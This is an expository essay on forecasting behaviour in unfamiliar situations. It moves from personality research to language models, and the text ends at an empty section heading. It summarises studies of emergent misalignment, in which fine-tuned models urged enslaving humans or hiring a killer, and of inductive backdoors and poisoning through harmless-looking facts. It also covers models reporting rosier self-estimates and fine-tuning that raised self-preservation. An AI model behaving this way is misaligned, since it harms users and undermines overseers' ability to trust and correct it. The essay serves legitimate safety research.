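Descriptions of a person's past behavior and of his motives can lead to opposite predictions about a new situation. A man who has turned down nearly every invitation for ten years could be called unsociable, which suggests that he would ignore a telephone line where strangers chat anonymously. But if he longs for company and fears rejection, he may be eager to call, since nobody there would know who he was. His call would surprise people who knew only his past behavior, even though he had wanted company all along.

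Alston concludes that evidence about consistency has little bearing on which kind of description psychologists should use, because steady desires can produce unsteady behaviour. I.e. Newcomb's 0.14 is a problem for "outgoing" as a frequency of response, but not for the idea that each boy had settled wants. The price is that desires and beliefs are harder to pin down. As with a mask, the forecaster needs evidence of the man's fear beforehand, perhaps from noticing that he accepts invitations when he is sure of his welcome. (Some researchers now borrow correlations between human traits to forecast how further training will change a language model.)

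### The brothers in the shelter

In 1993 the psychologists Avshalom Caspi and Terrie Moffitt argued that personality matters most when people enter unpredictable new situations, even though past behavior seems least useful as a guide there. In these situations people have to act but have no information about how to act well. They try to make the situation familiar, each in their own way, and the differences between them grow.

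Suppose a flood sends two brothers, one quarrelsome and one placid, to an overcrowded shelter where nobody is in charge. On Caspi and Moffitt's theory, they should differ more there than they did at home. The quarrelsome brother will see the other people as rivals for the blankets, while the placid one will see them as being in the same trouble as himself.

According to the theory, lasting change is also possible, and is likely when a new situation demands action, discourages the old responses, and makes it clear what to do instead. If both brothers joined the navy, where petty officers punish quarrels and drill recruits in everything from folding shirts to addressing a superior, the quarrelsome one's character might change. So leaving home could either exaggerate a person's character or alter it, depending on the guidance they received.

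If this is right, existing tendencies would show most clearly in a person's first response to a new situation, which would support the dispositional view. But larger differences between people aren't necessarily easier to predict. Suppose stable tendencies contribute one unit of the variance in how much people quarrel at home, and everything else contributes three. If the flood doubles both, the total variance doubles, but stable tendencies still account for only a quarter of it. The theory helps a forecaster only if new situations increase the stable part by a larger factor than the rest.

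Caspi and Moffitt's main evidence was a 1991 study of girls going through puberty, whom researchers had followed from birth. It tested whether puberty is stressful for every girl, only for those who mature unusually early or late, or only for those who mature early. The results supported the third possibility. The researchers then asked whether early puberty created new problems or magnified old ones. The girls who had the most difficulty had matured early and already had behaviour problems at nine, which suggests that early puberty magnified existing problems.

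A related study found that early-maturing girls were at greatest risk of delinquency in mixed-sex schools. Differences in delinquency between girls were also more stable there than in girls' schools. The researchers attributed this to the opportunities and rewards for delinquency. A tendency may therefore show more in a new setting because people have more opportunity to act on it, whether or not they lack guidance on how to behave.

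Puberty is also an imperfect test of a theory about unpredictable situations, because it lasts for years and most girls know roughly what is coming. Researchers can't assign early puberty at random, so girls who mature early may differ from the others in other ways. Later work has mostly repeated the magnification result without removing these problems. For example, Karen Rudolph and Wendy Troop-Gordon found in 2010 that early maturation predicted later depression in young people who were already vulnerable to it. Testing the theory directly would require measuring people's behaviour and then putting similar people into a new situation, some with guidance and some without.

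### Red lights and strangers

Research on "situational strength" does compare situations that give people more or less guidance about how to act. Mischel introduced the idea in the 1970s. In a strong situation, such as a red traffic light, everybody knows what to do and has good reason to do it, so both bold and timid drivers stop. In a weak situation, people have to decide for themselves, so traits should matter more. In a 1982 experiment by Thomas Monson and colleagues, extraversion scores predicted students' talkativeness best when the other people present didn't press them to talk or to keep quiet. In 2009, Rustin Meyer and colleagues pooled studies of employees and found that conscientiousness predicted performance better in occupations that constrained people less. But William Cooper and Michael Withey, who reviewed the evidence that traits matter more in weak situations that same year,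 thought it surprisingly thin for such a widely held belief.

Weak situations aren't always new, though. A free Sunday at home is familiar but leaves almost everything open, while a passenger's first evacuation from an aircraft is new but comes with shouted instructions. The research therefore supports the part of Caspi and Moffitt's theory that concerns guidance but provides little evidence about novelty. It also shows that behavior isn't necessarily easier to predict when traits have more influence on it. A forecaster doesn't need to know a driver's character to predict that he will stop at a red light. Where traits matter most, forecasts that ignore them do badly, but even forecasts that use them may be less accurate than the one about the driver.

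The best evidence about novelty comes from shy children. The psychologist Jerome Kagan and his colleagues chose two-year-olds who were either very restrained or very spontaneous with unfamiliar people and things. At seven, most of the restrained children were quiet and avoided children and adults they didn't know, while most of the spontaneous ones talked and joined in. A restrained child meeting a new stranger already had a general wariness of strangers. The guide dog's trainer was looking for this sort of broad tendency when she wrote "comes between the handler and moving things". However, Kagan had picked children from the extremes, so his results are less informative about the many in between.

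In *Children's Behavioral Styles at Age 3*, Caspi, Harrington and colleagues (2003) studied nearly every child born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in a single year. When the children were three, an examiner who knew nothing about their past tested each one for 90 minutes and then rated 22 features of the child's behaviour. The researchers used these ratings to sort the children into five types. Eighty were "inhibited", meaning fearful and easily upset by the examiner, and 281 were "confident", meaning friendly and eager to explore the test materials.

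Twenty-three years later, the researchers reassessed 96 per cent of those still alive. On questionnaires, the inhibited group scored 0.42 standard deviations above average in avoiding danger and 0.31 below average in wanting to lead and influence others. The confident group scored 0.16 above average in wanting to lead. Given these scores, a randomly chosen member of the confident group would score higher in wanting to lead than a randomly chosen member of the inhibited group about 63 per cent of the time.

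It is remarkable that a child's behaviour during an hour and a half with a stranger predicts anything about them at 26. But the five types together account for only about 2 per cent of the variance in avoiding danger, much less than Mischel's ceiling. Nobody rated the same children in the same way at home with their parents, so it is unclear whether the unfamiliarity of the session made their personalities easier to see.

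### Sixty thousand people in one model

Trait research studies a few tendencies at a time. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to predict people's choices in any experiment that can be described in words. They collected data from 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and turned each session into plain text. In one experiment, participants chose repeatedly between two slot machines and saw how many points each choice won. To build their model, Centaur, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to predict only the words that recorded a person's choice.

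The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to what the person really chose. A lower score is better, and an even bet between two options scores 0.69. They also tried Centaur on experiments that differed more and more from its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets but kept the same task underneath. Another had three slot machines, when the training data had only two or more than three. A third used logic problems based on the American law-school admission test, and the training data contained no logical reasoning. The comparison was with Llama before fine-tuning and with models that psychologists had designed for the particular kind of task. The percentages below convert each score back into a typical probability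 (a geometric mean):

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, known experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Magic carpets | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logic problems | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

Centaur won every comparison and also did well on six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. The result for three slot machines makes Centaur look slightly better than it is, because the psychologists' model did little better than guessing among three options, and even the unmodified Llama easily beat that model.

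These experiments were new to Centaur, but most of the choices it predicted weren't people's first responses. When it predicts a person's fiftieth choice, its input includes the previous forty-nine. If each person makes a hundred choices, the first counts for one per cent of the score. People in such experiments often repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can use those patterns to make predictions without any information about the task.

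Several critics suspect that Centaur does this. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that it could beat the psychologists' models even with no task in the text, but did worse than those models on some tasks when the record of earlier choices was removed. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested it on the four tasks where it had done best. It still beat the psychologists' models on all four after they deleted the instructions, but on only two after they deleted everything except the list of choices.

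Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order always to press J. Centaur still predicted the keys people had actually pressed, and again beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. This test seems to be weaker evidence for that than the others, because the text still showed people pressing other keys, and a good forecaster who saw that would also disregard the order. Centaur predicted better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some information about the task.

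Letting a model make all the choices itself is another way to find out what it has learned. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur this way with two slot machines, one paying out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and swapped the payout rates after 50 choices. People notice such a swap after a few losses and change machines. As in the touch-screen test, always predicting a repeat would do well but miss the change. Centaur changed over only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the losing machine to the end. On a task from its training data, it also didn't explore more when it had more choices ahead, whereas people do. This conflicts with the results of Binz and colleagues, who had reported much more human-like exploration on that task.

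Namazova and colleagues' last test used a card-sorting game that was not in Centaur's training data. The player has to work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. A model designed for the game predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur played the game itself, it made many more mistakes than people, often sticking to a rule that no longer worked. The test did put Centaur in a new situation, though it covered only one game and the competing model was designed for that game.

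*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought, and so models behaviour without cognition. A forecaster can use Centaur without a mechanism if its forecasts are right, but she can then judge how far to trust it on a new unfamiliar task only by its accuracy on earlier ones, which has been mixed.

Centaur also can't yet be used to test whether Caspi and Moffitt were right. According to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, its training data leave out participants' personality traits, though the researchers hope to add them. When a participant starts an unfamiliar task, Centaur's forecast is based only on the instructions and the first question, so it is the same for a bold person as for a timid one.

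## What decides how a trained model acts outside its training?

Centaur is a language model that predicts human behavior. People also want to predict how language models behave, which is easier in one respect. Anyone who has a model can give it the same input a thousand times, and it will have no memory of the earlier runs, whereas nobody can return Alice to the minute before her choice to see what she does the second time.

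Suppose a hotel uses a language model to answer guests' emails, and a guest asks whether she may bring her tortoise. The hotel's instructions mention only dogs and cats, and the model's training contained nothing about tortoises in hotels. The model replies that the tortoise is welcome. When the manager runs the same email through the model a thousand times, about 700 of the replies say yes and 300 say no. Whether the first yes was "already there" depends on what one takes as given:

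| What somebody knows before the reply | What this settles |
|---|---|
| The training data and the training program | Neither the answer nor its odds, because another training seed would give other weights |
| The finished weights and the email | The odds, which are 0.7 for yes |
| The weights, the email and the sampling seed | The answer, which is yes |

The weights don't change after training, so the model already had a 0.7 probability of answering yes before anyone at the hotel had thought about tortoises. Random sampling then determined that this particular answer was yes. If the developers had trained the model again with a different seed, the new model might have had only a 0.4 probability of answering yes.

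Each fragment the program draws becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early draw can determine much of the reply. If the reply begins with "Unfortunately", the rest will almost certainly be a refusal. The exact wording is much harder to predict than the gist. Even if the most likely fragment has a probability of 0.99 at each of a hundred steps, the most likely whole reply will appear in only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the replays.

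### A hundred copies of BERT

A 2020 study by Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how much the training seed matters. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same data and differed only in the seed, which changed the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small part added to the model. On ordinary test questions, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

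McCoy and his colleagues then tested the copies on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but some copies always said it did, while others got such pairs right about two thirds of the time. In the training data, sentences that shared all their words usually did follow from one another, so a copy could do well either by relying mostly on shared words or by attending to who did what to whom. As with the sealed box, two different rules could give the same answers on familiar cases. All 100 copies started from the same BERT, so the random seed for a short round of fine-tuning was enough to make them behave differently.

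In the same year Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, called this problem underspecification and found it in several kinds of model. For example, they trained models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models did about equally well on photographs from familiar cameras, but their results varied more on a type of camera left out of the training data, so a hospital could not use the usual test on familiar cameras to choose between them.

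Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked such differences over the course of training. For each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, they compared the probabilities that five runs assigned to the next fragment of ordinary text. They measured the difference between runs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible fragments, where *p* and *q* are the two runs' probabilities. It is zero when the two runs' probabilities are identical. If one run assigns 0.8 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", and another assigns 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19.

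For the first few steps, all the runs gave nearly equal probability to every text fragment, so their predictions were alike. They soon learned how common each word is, which made their predictions even more similar. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, they began to use the surrounding text, and their predictions diverged sharply. All the runs were steadily getting better at predicting text during this time, so they were improving in different ways. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more similar again, but runs of the smallest model ended up about as different from each other as when they started.

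Agreement between the runs also varied by type of word. It was high for common words and for words like "the" and "of", and lower for nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, the runs disagreed more at the end of training than before it began. This suggests that the seed matters most where the training data provide the least evidence, which would make a model's first response to an unfamiliar situation harder to predict. But even the rare words appeared in training, so they are an imperfect test of unfamiliar situations. Agreement also improved with size, so much larger models may agree more.

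Disagreement about the next word is also different from disagreement about broader behavior, such as whether to deceive a user. We have less evidence on how much these broader tendencies vary between runs, though a set of experiments on insecure computer code provides some.

### Six thousand insecure programs

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time when given similar new requests.

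The researchers then asked it eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and advice to a user tired of their husband to consider hiring a killer. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and rated 20 per cent of them misaligned, meaning contrary to human values. The figure for GPT-4o before fine-tuning was zero. After fine-tuning, it was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for some weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

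To find out what caused it, they trained other models for comparison:

- Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way.
- Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but they didn't volunteer harm across unrelated subjects. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

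The second comparison is the most informative because the programs were identical and only the request changed. Betley and colleagues think a model's behavior outside its training depends on the intention the training data seem to show.

To check whether the result depended on the random seed, the researchers trained a smaller open model from Alibaba five times on each kind of code. After about 40 training steps, the models trained on insecure code began, on average, to differ from those trained on secure code, and they gave steadily more probability to misaligned answers. The direction of the change therefore doesn't seem to be due to one unusual seed, but five runs are too few to estimate how often a seed would produce a different result.

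Few people seem to have expected this effect. The team found it by accident, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts failed to predict it in a pre-registered survey. Their failure doesn't show that the response was unrelated to the model's existing tendencies. The experts could have missed it because they hadn't seen the relevant tendencies, just as someone who had tried only the first three notches of the sealed box wouldn't have predicted the peg at 3½.

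Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn to give bad answers on only one subject, but that the general solution, giving bad answers on every subject, is more stable and efficient, so the model's inductive bias favours it. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that the fine-tuning rewards malice in code while nothing pushes the model to behave well elsewhere. This would explain why nothing stopped the change from spreading, but not why the other answers became harmful rather than merely careless or dull.

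A rate of 20 per cent is also easy to misread. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes repeating the training and asking the model what it would do as ruler of the world. To the researchers' surprise, it said that it would make kindness mandatory. But at a rate of 20 per cent, four answers in five should be harmless, and a tester would need 14 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad one. The rate also depends on who judges the answers, what they count as bad and which questions the model is asked. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models with similar overall rates can differ a lot in which behaviours have changed.

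Models give misaligned answers more often when the questions look more like the training data. Asking for the answer as Python code increased misalignment in the insecure-code models and revealed it in some that had seemed unaffected. Betley and colleagues found the same effect with lists of numbers. They told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue the lists, which produced many numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Then they trained a fresh copy on the lists without the instruction. This copy also gave misaligned answers, most often when the question was laid out like the lists.

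### Old names for birds

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others describe odder cases, in which the training data contain nothing harmful. They fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For instance, it could say that the United States has 38 states.

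In another experiment, researchers trained a model to answer like the Terminator of the second film, a robot that protects people. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, the model answered like the murderous Terminator of that film. The year acted as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. People usually create a backdoor by training the model on examples of the trigger together with the bad behaviour, but this training included no such examples. The model had learned about the films only in its earlier, general training.

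Qureshi, who interviewed Evans about this work, describes a third case in which the researchers added 90 facts about one man to the training data. The facts were harmless, such as his favourite soup and composer, and a careful inspector could have read all 90 without finding anything to object to. But they fit Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify as him.

These results suggest that it is hard to forecast a model's behaviour from its latest training data alone. A forecaster who reads a list of old bird names might predict that the model will use old bird names. But the list fits a person using an outdated bird guide in 2026 equally well. To predict that the model would also say there are 38 states, the forecaster would have to know what it already associated with such names and which of those associations the training would strengthen.

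### Characters learned earlier

Quanta Magazine (2025) described the insecure-code models as having grouped bad code with other harmful material from their training, such as Nazism and murder. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, develop this idea into a general theory. They start by noting that most of a model's training consists of predicting text by and about people. To continue a story about a woman who wants a recommendation from a colleague who secretly wants the same job, the model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. In this way it learns to simulate a very large number of characters, or personas.

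The companies then train the model on conversations between a user and a helpful character called the Assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* formally treats this training as evidence about who the Assistant is. The training raises the weight of characters who would have given the answers in the training data and lowers the weight of those who would not. This leaves a distribution of possible Assistants, and the conversation and random sampling affect which one appears on a given occasion. One can then predict what the model will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

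A calculation with invented numbers shows how this accounts for the insecure code result. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is an honest programmer rather than a saboteur. An honest programmer leaves a security hole in 1 of every 20 programs, and a saboteur in 1 of every 2. By Bayes' rule, each insecure program multiplies the odds of a saboteur by ten, so after three the odds are even. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it and the odds would not have changed, which matches what Betley and colleagues found when they changed only the request.

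This is a dispositional explanation, since it says that the tendency behind the surprising answers existed before the fine-tuning that brought it out. Such an explanation needs evidence besides the behavior it explains. Otherwise, any change, whether to a malicious or a Victorian character, could be explained by saying that the character was already in the model. For the malicious character, there is other evidence. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger when fine-tuning made it misaligned. Strengthening one of these patterns made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Betley and colleagues also got misaligned answers from a model that had been trained only to predict text, never as an assistant.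 Qureshi reports that in OpenAI's own replication, the model's written reasoning mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona".

By this calculation, 6,000 insecure programs should make the saboteur almost certain, yet GPT-4o still gave harmless answers about 80 per cent of the time. Perhaps the training selected a milder character, such as a sarcastic programmer who is careless with other people's servers but otherwise friendly. Or perhaps training resembles Bayes' rule only loosely. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict claim that fine-tuning is Bayesian updating is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

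Marks and colleagues don't claim that the theory explains everything a model does, or that the model always stays in character. A model can learn new skills in later training that no earlier character had. They attribute mistakes such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounting the letters in "strawberry", to a program with limited abilities playing the character badly. That may be right, but the theory can't predict such mistakes without some way to tell in advance when the program will play the character badly.

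One of their own experiments is harder to explain this way. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. On heads the Assistant would work out a probability with dice, and on tails it would help to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the *user's* voice. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. On 50 variations of this test, the same model before its training as an assistant usually gave heads and tails about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences don't affect how a coin lands, and nobody had trained the model to write the user's messages. So training the Assistant had changed the model's behaviour in a case where asking "What would the Assistant do?" gives no prediction.

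The theory's main limitation is that it doesn't predict which character training will select. It can explain after the fact why training selected a nineteenth-century character, but training could instead have selected a lover of old bird guides. Marks and colleagues expect that the theory may fit less well as companies do more of the later training, though they hadn't noticed this during 2025, when such training increased greatly.

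### Distance instead of character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data rather than the work of an evil persona. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity, as lists of numbers, while it read the training data. They averaged these lists and measured how far the activity for each of 822 other questions was from the average. After fine-tuning, the questions whose activity had been closest to the average tended to get the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, against about −0.07 for the models without the fine-tuning.

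This applies Shepard's idea to a trained model, using a map that comes from the model rather than from the responses to be predicted. But the correlation of −0.73 slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out much of the noise, and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest. A forecast of a single answer would be less accurate. Li and colleagues also had to know that the training data were harmful, so the method predicts where harm will appear but not whether there will be any.

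Li and colleagues report three results against the persona theory. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average, although the content was the same. Other researchers had claimed that misaligned models share a single internal direction, and that removing it corrects their behaviour. When Li and colleagues took this direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model's rate of misaligned answers rose from about 4 to 15 per cent. And when they told ordinary models to be evil, the answers were on average no worse for questions near the insecure code than for questions far from it.

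The last result varied among the four models that Li and colleagues told to be evil. One showed almost the same relation to distance as when it was fine-tuned, and another showed the opposite. The persona theory also allows for several characters rather than a single villain, with the wording of a question affecting which one the model plays. So these experiments are strong evidence against a complete change of personality, but much weaker evidence against the theory as Marks and colleagues state it. On either account, what a model learned before fine-tuning helps determine how fine-tuning will change its behavior.

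Li and colleagues found that small changes to a question can also shift a model's answers, which makes them harder to forecast. They added a random fragment or two to the end of each of the eight standard questions, which hardly changed the meaning. The average harm score of the answers then moved by 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Some of this movement must be chance, since each average came from only 30 sampled answers. But a direction fitted to the models' earlier answers predicted part of it, so the fragments did affect the scores. Distance from the training data was almost useless as a predictor here. Similarly, the hotel's odds of 0.7 apply to the exact wording of one email, and even an extra comma might change them.

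### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

If a model gives a bad answer to an unfamiliar question, asking again may produce the same bad answer or a different one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this difference to ask how very capable systems are likely to fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal would make the same kind of error each time, while a "hot mess" would make inconsistent errors that don't serve any one goal.

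To separate the two, they borrow a standard piece of statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the hotel doesn't allow tortoises, and an improved model says yes in only two replies out of ten. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the target is 0 and the model's average answer is 0.2. The squared bias is then 0.2² = 0.04, and the variance is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. The average squared error is their sum, 0.20, so the incoherence is 0.16 ÷ 0.20 = 0.8.

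Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from several models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They mostly calculated the share using logarithms, and found much the same pattern using squares.

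Long reasoning could be a sign of a hard question. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than usual for that question. Answers with longer reasoning were still more incoherent, although about equally accurate. This addresses most of the concern, but a model may reason for longer when its first steps have already left it undecided.

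The effect of capability was mixed. As models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family got larger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. Their errors on the hardest questions became, if anything, less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to that point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Averaging several answers helped, since variance falls in inverse proportion to the number averaged, but averaging isn't possible for irreversible actions such as deleting a file.

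From all this Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measurements support that less strongly than the conclusion suggests. For one thing, incoherence can rise just because a model improves. With a single yes-or-no question, the arithmetic gives:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
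|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |

On such a question, incoherence is the share of right answers. A model that is wrong one time in twenty scores 0.95 and a model that is wrong half the time scores 0.5, although most people would call the first more reliable. Over a whole set of questions, higher accuracy doesn't automatically raise incoherence, because the measure adds up the variance and the error separately before dividing the variance by the error. If the few remaining errors are on questions that the model always gets wrong, incoherence falls, as it did for Qwen3 on easy questions.

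If the insecure-code model had a 20 per cent chance of giving a misaligned answer to every question, its incoherence would be 0.8, and its failures would look mostly like accidents. But its misaligned answers resulted from a lasting change in its weights, and a user who asked enough questions could count on seeing some. A tendency can be completely stable and still show itself only occasionally, as with Peirce's die, which would also count as highly incoherent by this standard.

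Bias isn't a good sign of a wrong goal either. A model that always gives the same wrong answer about a chemical reaction has a large bias, but it is probably mistaken about chemistry. Varied results can also come from a single goal, as with a burglar who tries a different door every night. Hägele and colleagues measured results, such as which tests a repaired program passed, rather than aims. They also chose tasks where the right answer was clear and, in their view, the training target wasn't wrong. When the target is wrong, they say, bias could come to dominate as models improve, and this would include a model whose training data were full of insecure code.

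Finally, their variance covers the sampling and some changes to the examples in the input, but not the training seed. Statisticians originally used the same formula for models trained repeatedly. The difference can be large. Suppose 100 copies of BERT, trained with different seeds, each give the same answer every time, but 60 label "the lawyer visited the doctor" as following from the input and 40 label it as not following. Each copy has a variance of zero, but the variance across copies is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A forecaster who has the training data but hasn't seen the finished model has to account for all of that variance.

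## How well can a model's behaviour in new settings be forecast?

That forecaster could also train a different model on the same data and observe the result. Hunter and colleagues compared this method with several others for forecasting how strengthening one trait changes a model's other traits. Their 24 traits included power-seeking, flattery, agreeableness, cooperation and a liking for risk. They used a small Qwen model, the same model before its training as an assistant, and a much larger model from Nvidia.

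The researchers tried to strengthen each trait in up to four ways: asking for it in a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins), showing the model eight examples, fine-tuning it on 50, or using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produced high-scoring answers. After each attempt they measured all 24 traits, and they call the changes in the other 23 "spillover". To measure changes, they stretched both ends of the 0-to-100 scoring scale, so that a rise from 90 to 98 counts almost four times as much as one from 50 to 60, and then divided by the standard deviation. Spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the target trait.

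Hunter and colleagues scored each forecast by its rank correlation with the spillover from fine-tuning, which is 1 if the forecast puts all the effects in the right order and 0 if it is no help. The last column below converts this into the chance of putting two randomly chosen effects in the right order, assuming that forecasts and effects follow bell curves:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation | Two effects in the right order |
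|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 | 76% |
| A system prompt asking for the same trait | 0.58 | 70% |
| General drift | 0.58 | 70% |
| Judgement of Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 | 62% |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 | 61% |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 | 58% |

The best method is an experiment, because someone must first carry out the training on another model. Claude Opus 5.5 had only the definitions and questions. Adding a theory of how training generalises did not clearly improve its forecasts.

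"Drift" is the average change in a trait when the researchers fine-tuned the same model for various other traits. A forecast based on drift ignores the content of the latest training, yet it did as well as one based on system prompts. For the small Qwen model, the drift pointed strongly towards the version before assistant training. One explanation is that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the assistant training. If so, part of the new behaviour comes from tendencies the model had before that training, as one would expect on the dispositional view. Fine-tuning on examples that targeted no particular trait gave a weaker forecast, at 0.34, so drift probably has other causes too.

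Correlations between traits in humans sometimes predicted the wrong direction of change in the models. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable, but fine-tuning the models to cooperate lowered their agreeableness by 0.52 and raised their willingness to help with harmful requests by 0.84. Fine-tuning models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. Training a model for a harmful trait is a poor way to find such links, because spillover in one direction predicted spillover in the other at only 0.18.

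Spillover also depended on how a trait was strengthened. Spillover from reinforcement learning correlated with spillover from fine-tuning at only 0.42, which the persona selection model doesn't explain.

Each combination of trait, method and model had only one training run, so some individual effects may be due to the random seed. This would usually lower the agreement between models, but the models learned from the same examples, and shared quirks in those examples could raise it. Some traits also overlap in meaning, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, which makes forecasting look easier than it is. A single automated judge scored all the answers. A second judge re-scored 1,200 of them, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92, but both judges are language models and could make the same mistakes. The researchers only spot-checked the scores against human ratings.

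### Asking the model about itself

A hotel manager might ask the model whether it would promise a guest something the hotel doesn't allow. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how much such answers reveal. One of its nine tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, separately for each academic subject, and then asked the model to estimate those rates. One model, Llama 3.3, estimated 0 per cent for every subject, which was wrong and didn't indicate the subjects in which it gave way most often.

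Across twelve models (counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately), the average correlation between these self-reports and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models were shown the exact test questions. But when Blandfort and Pawar showed a model the questions and asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, its answers predicted its own behaviour slightly better, with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves correlated with that model's behaviour at 0.35, and the average measured behaviour of other models correlated with it at 0.53.

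The answers contain some information, but hardly any of it is specific to the model giving them. This resembles Mead's account of a person who has never been in a burning building and describes how people expect him to act in one. The answers were also biased in the models' favour. When a high rate would be harmful, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general.

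Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour, though the results don't rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. This taught the models to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but it also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how they had behaved before the fine-tuning.

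The figure of 0.53 is an average over very different tests. Models largely agree on which academic subjects are hard, and there the correlation between other models' results and a model's accuracy was 0.83. In one test of models working as agents under a set policy, the correlation was −0.09. Other models are therefore a poor guide where models differ most, and self-reports did not make up for this. Trying the model on newly invented scenarios similar to the real test gave an average correlation of only 0.14. Questions that their writer thinks closely resemble a situation can still be a poor sample of it.

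### Predicting decisions from beliefs

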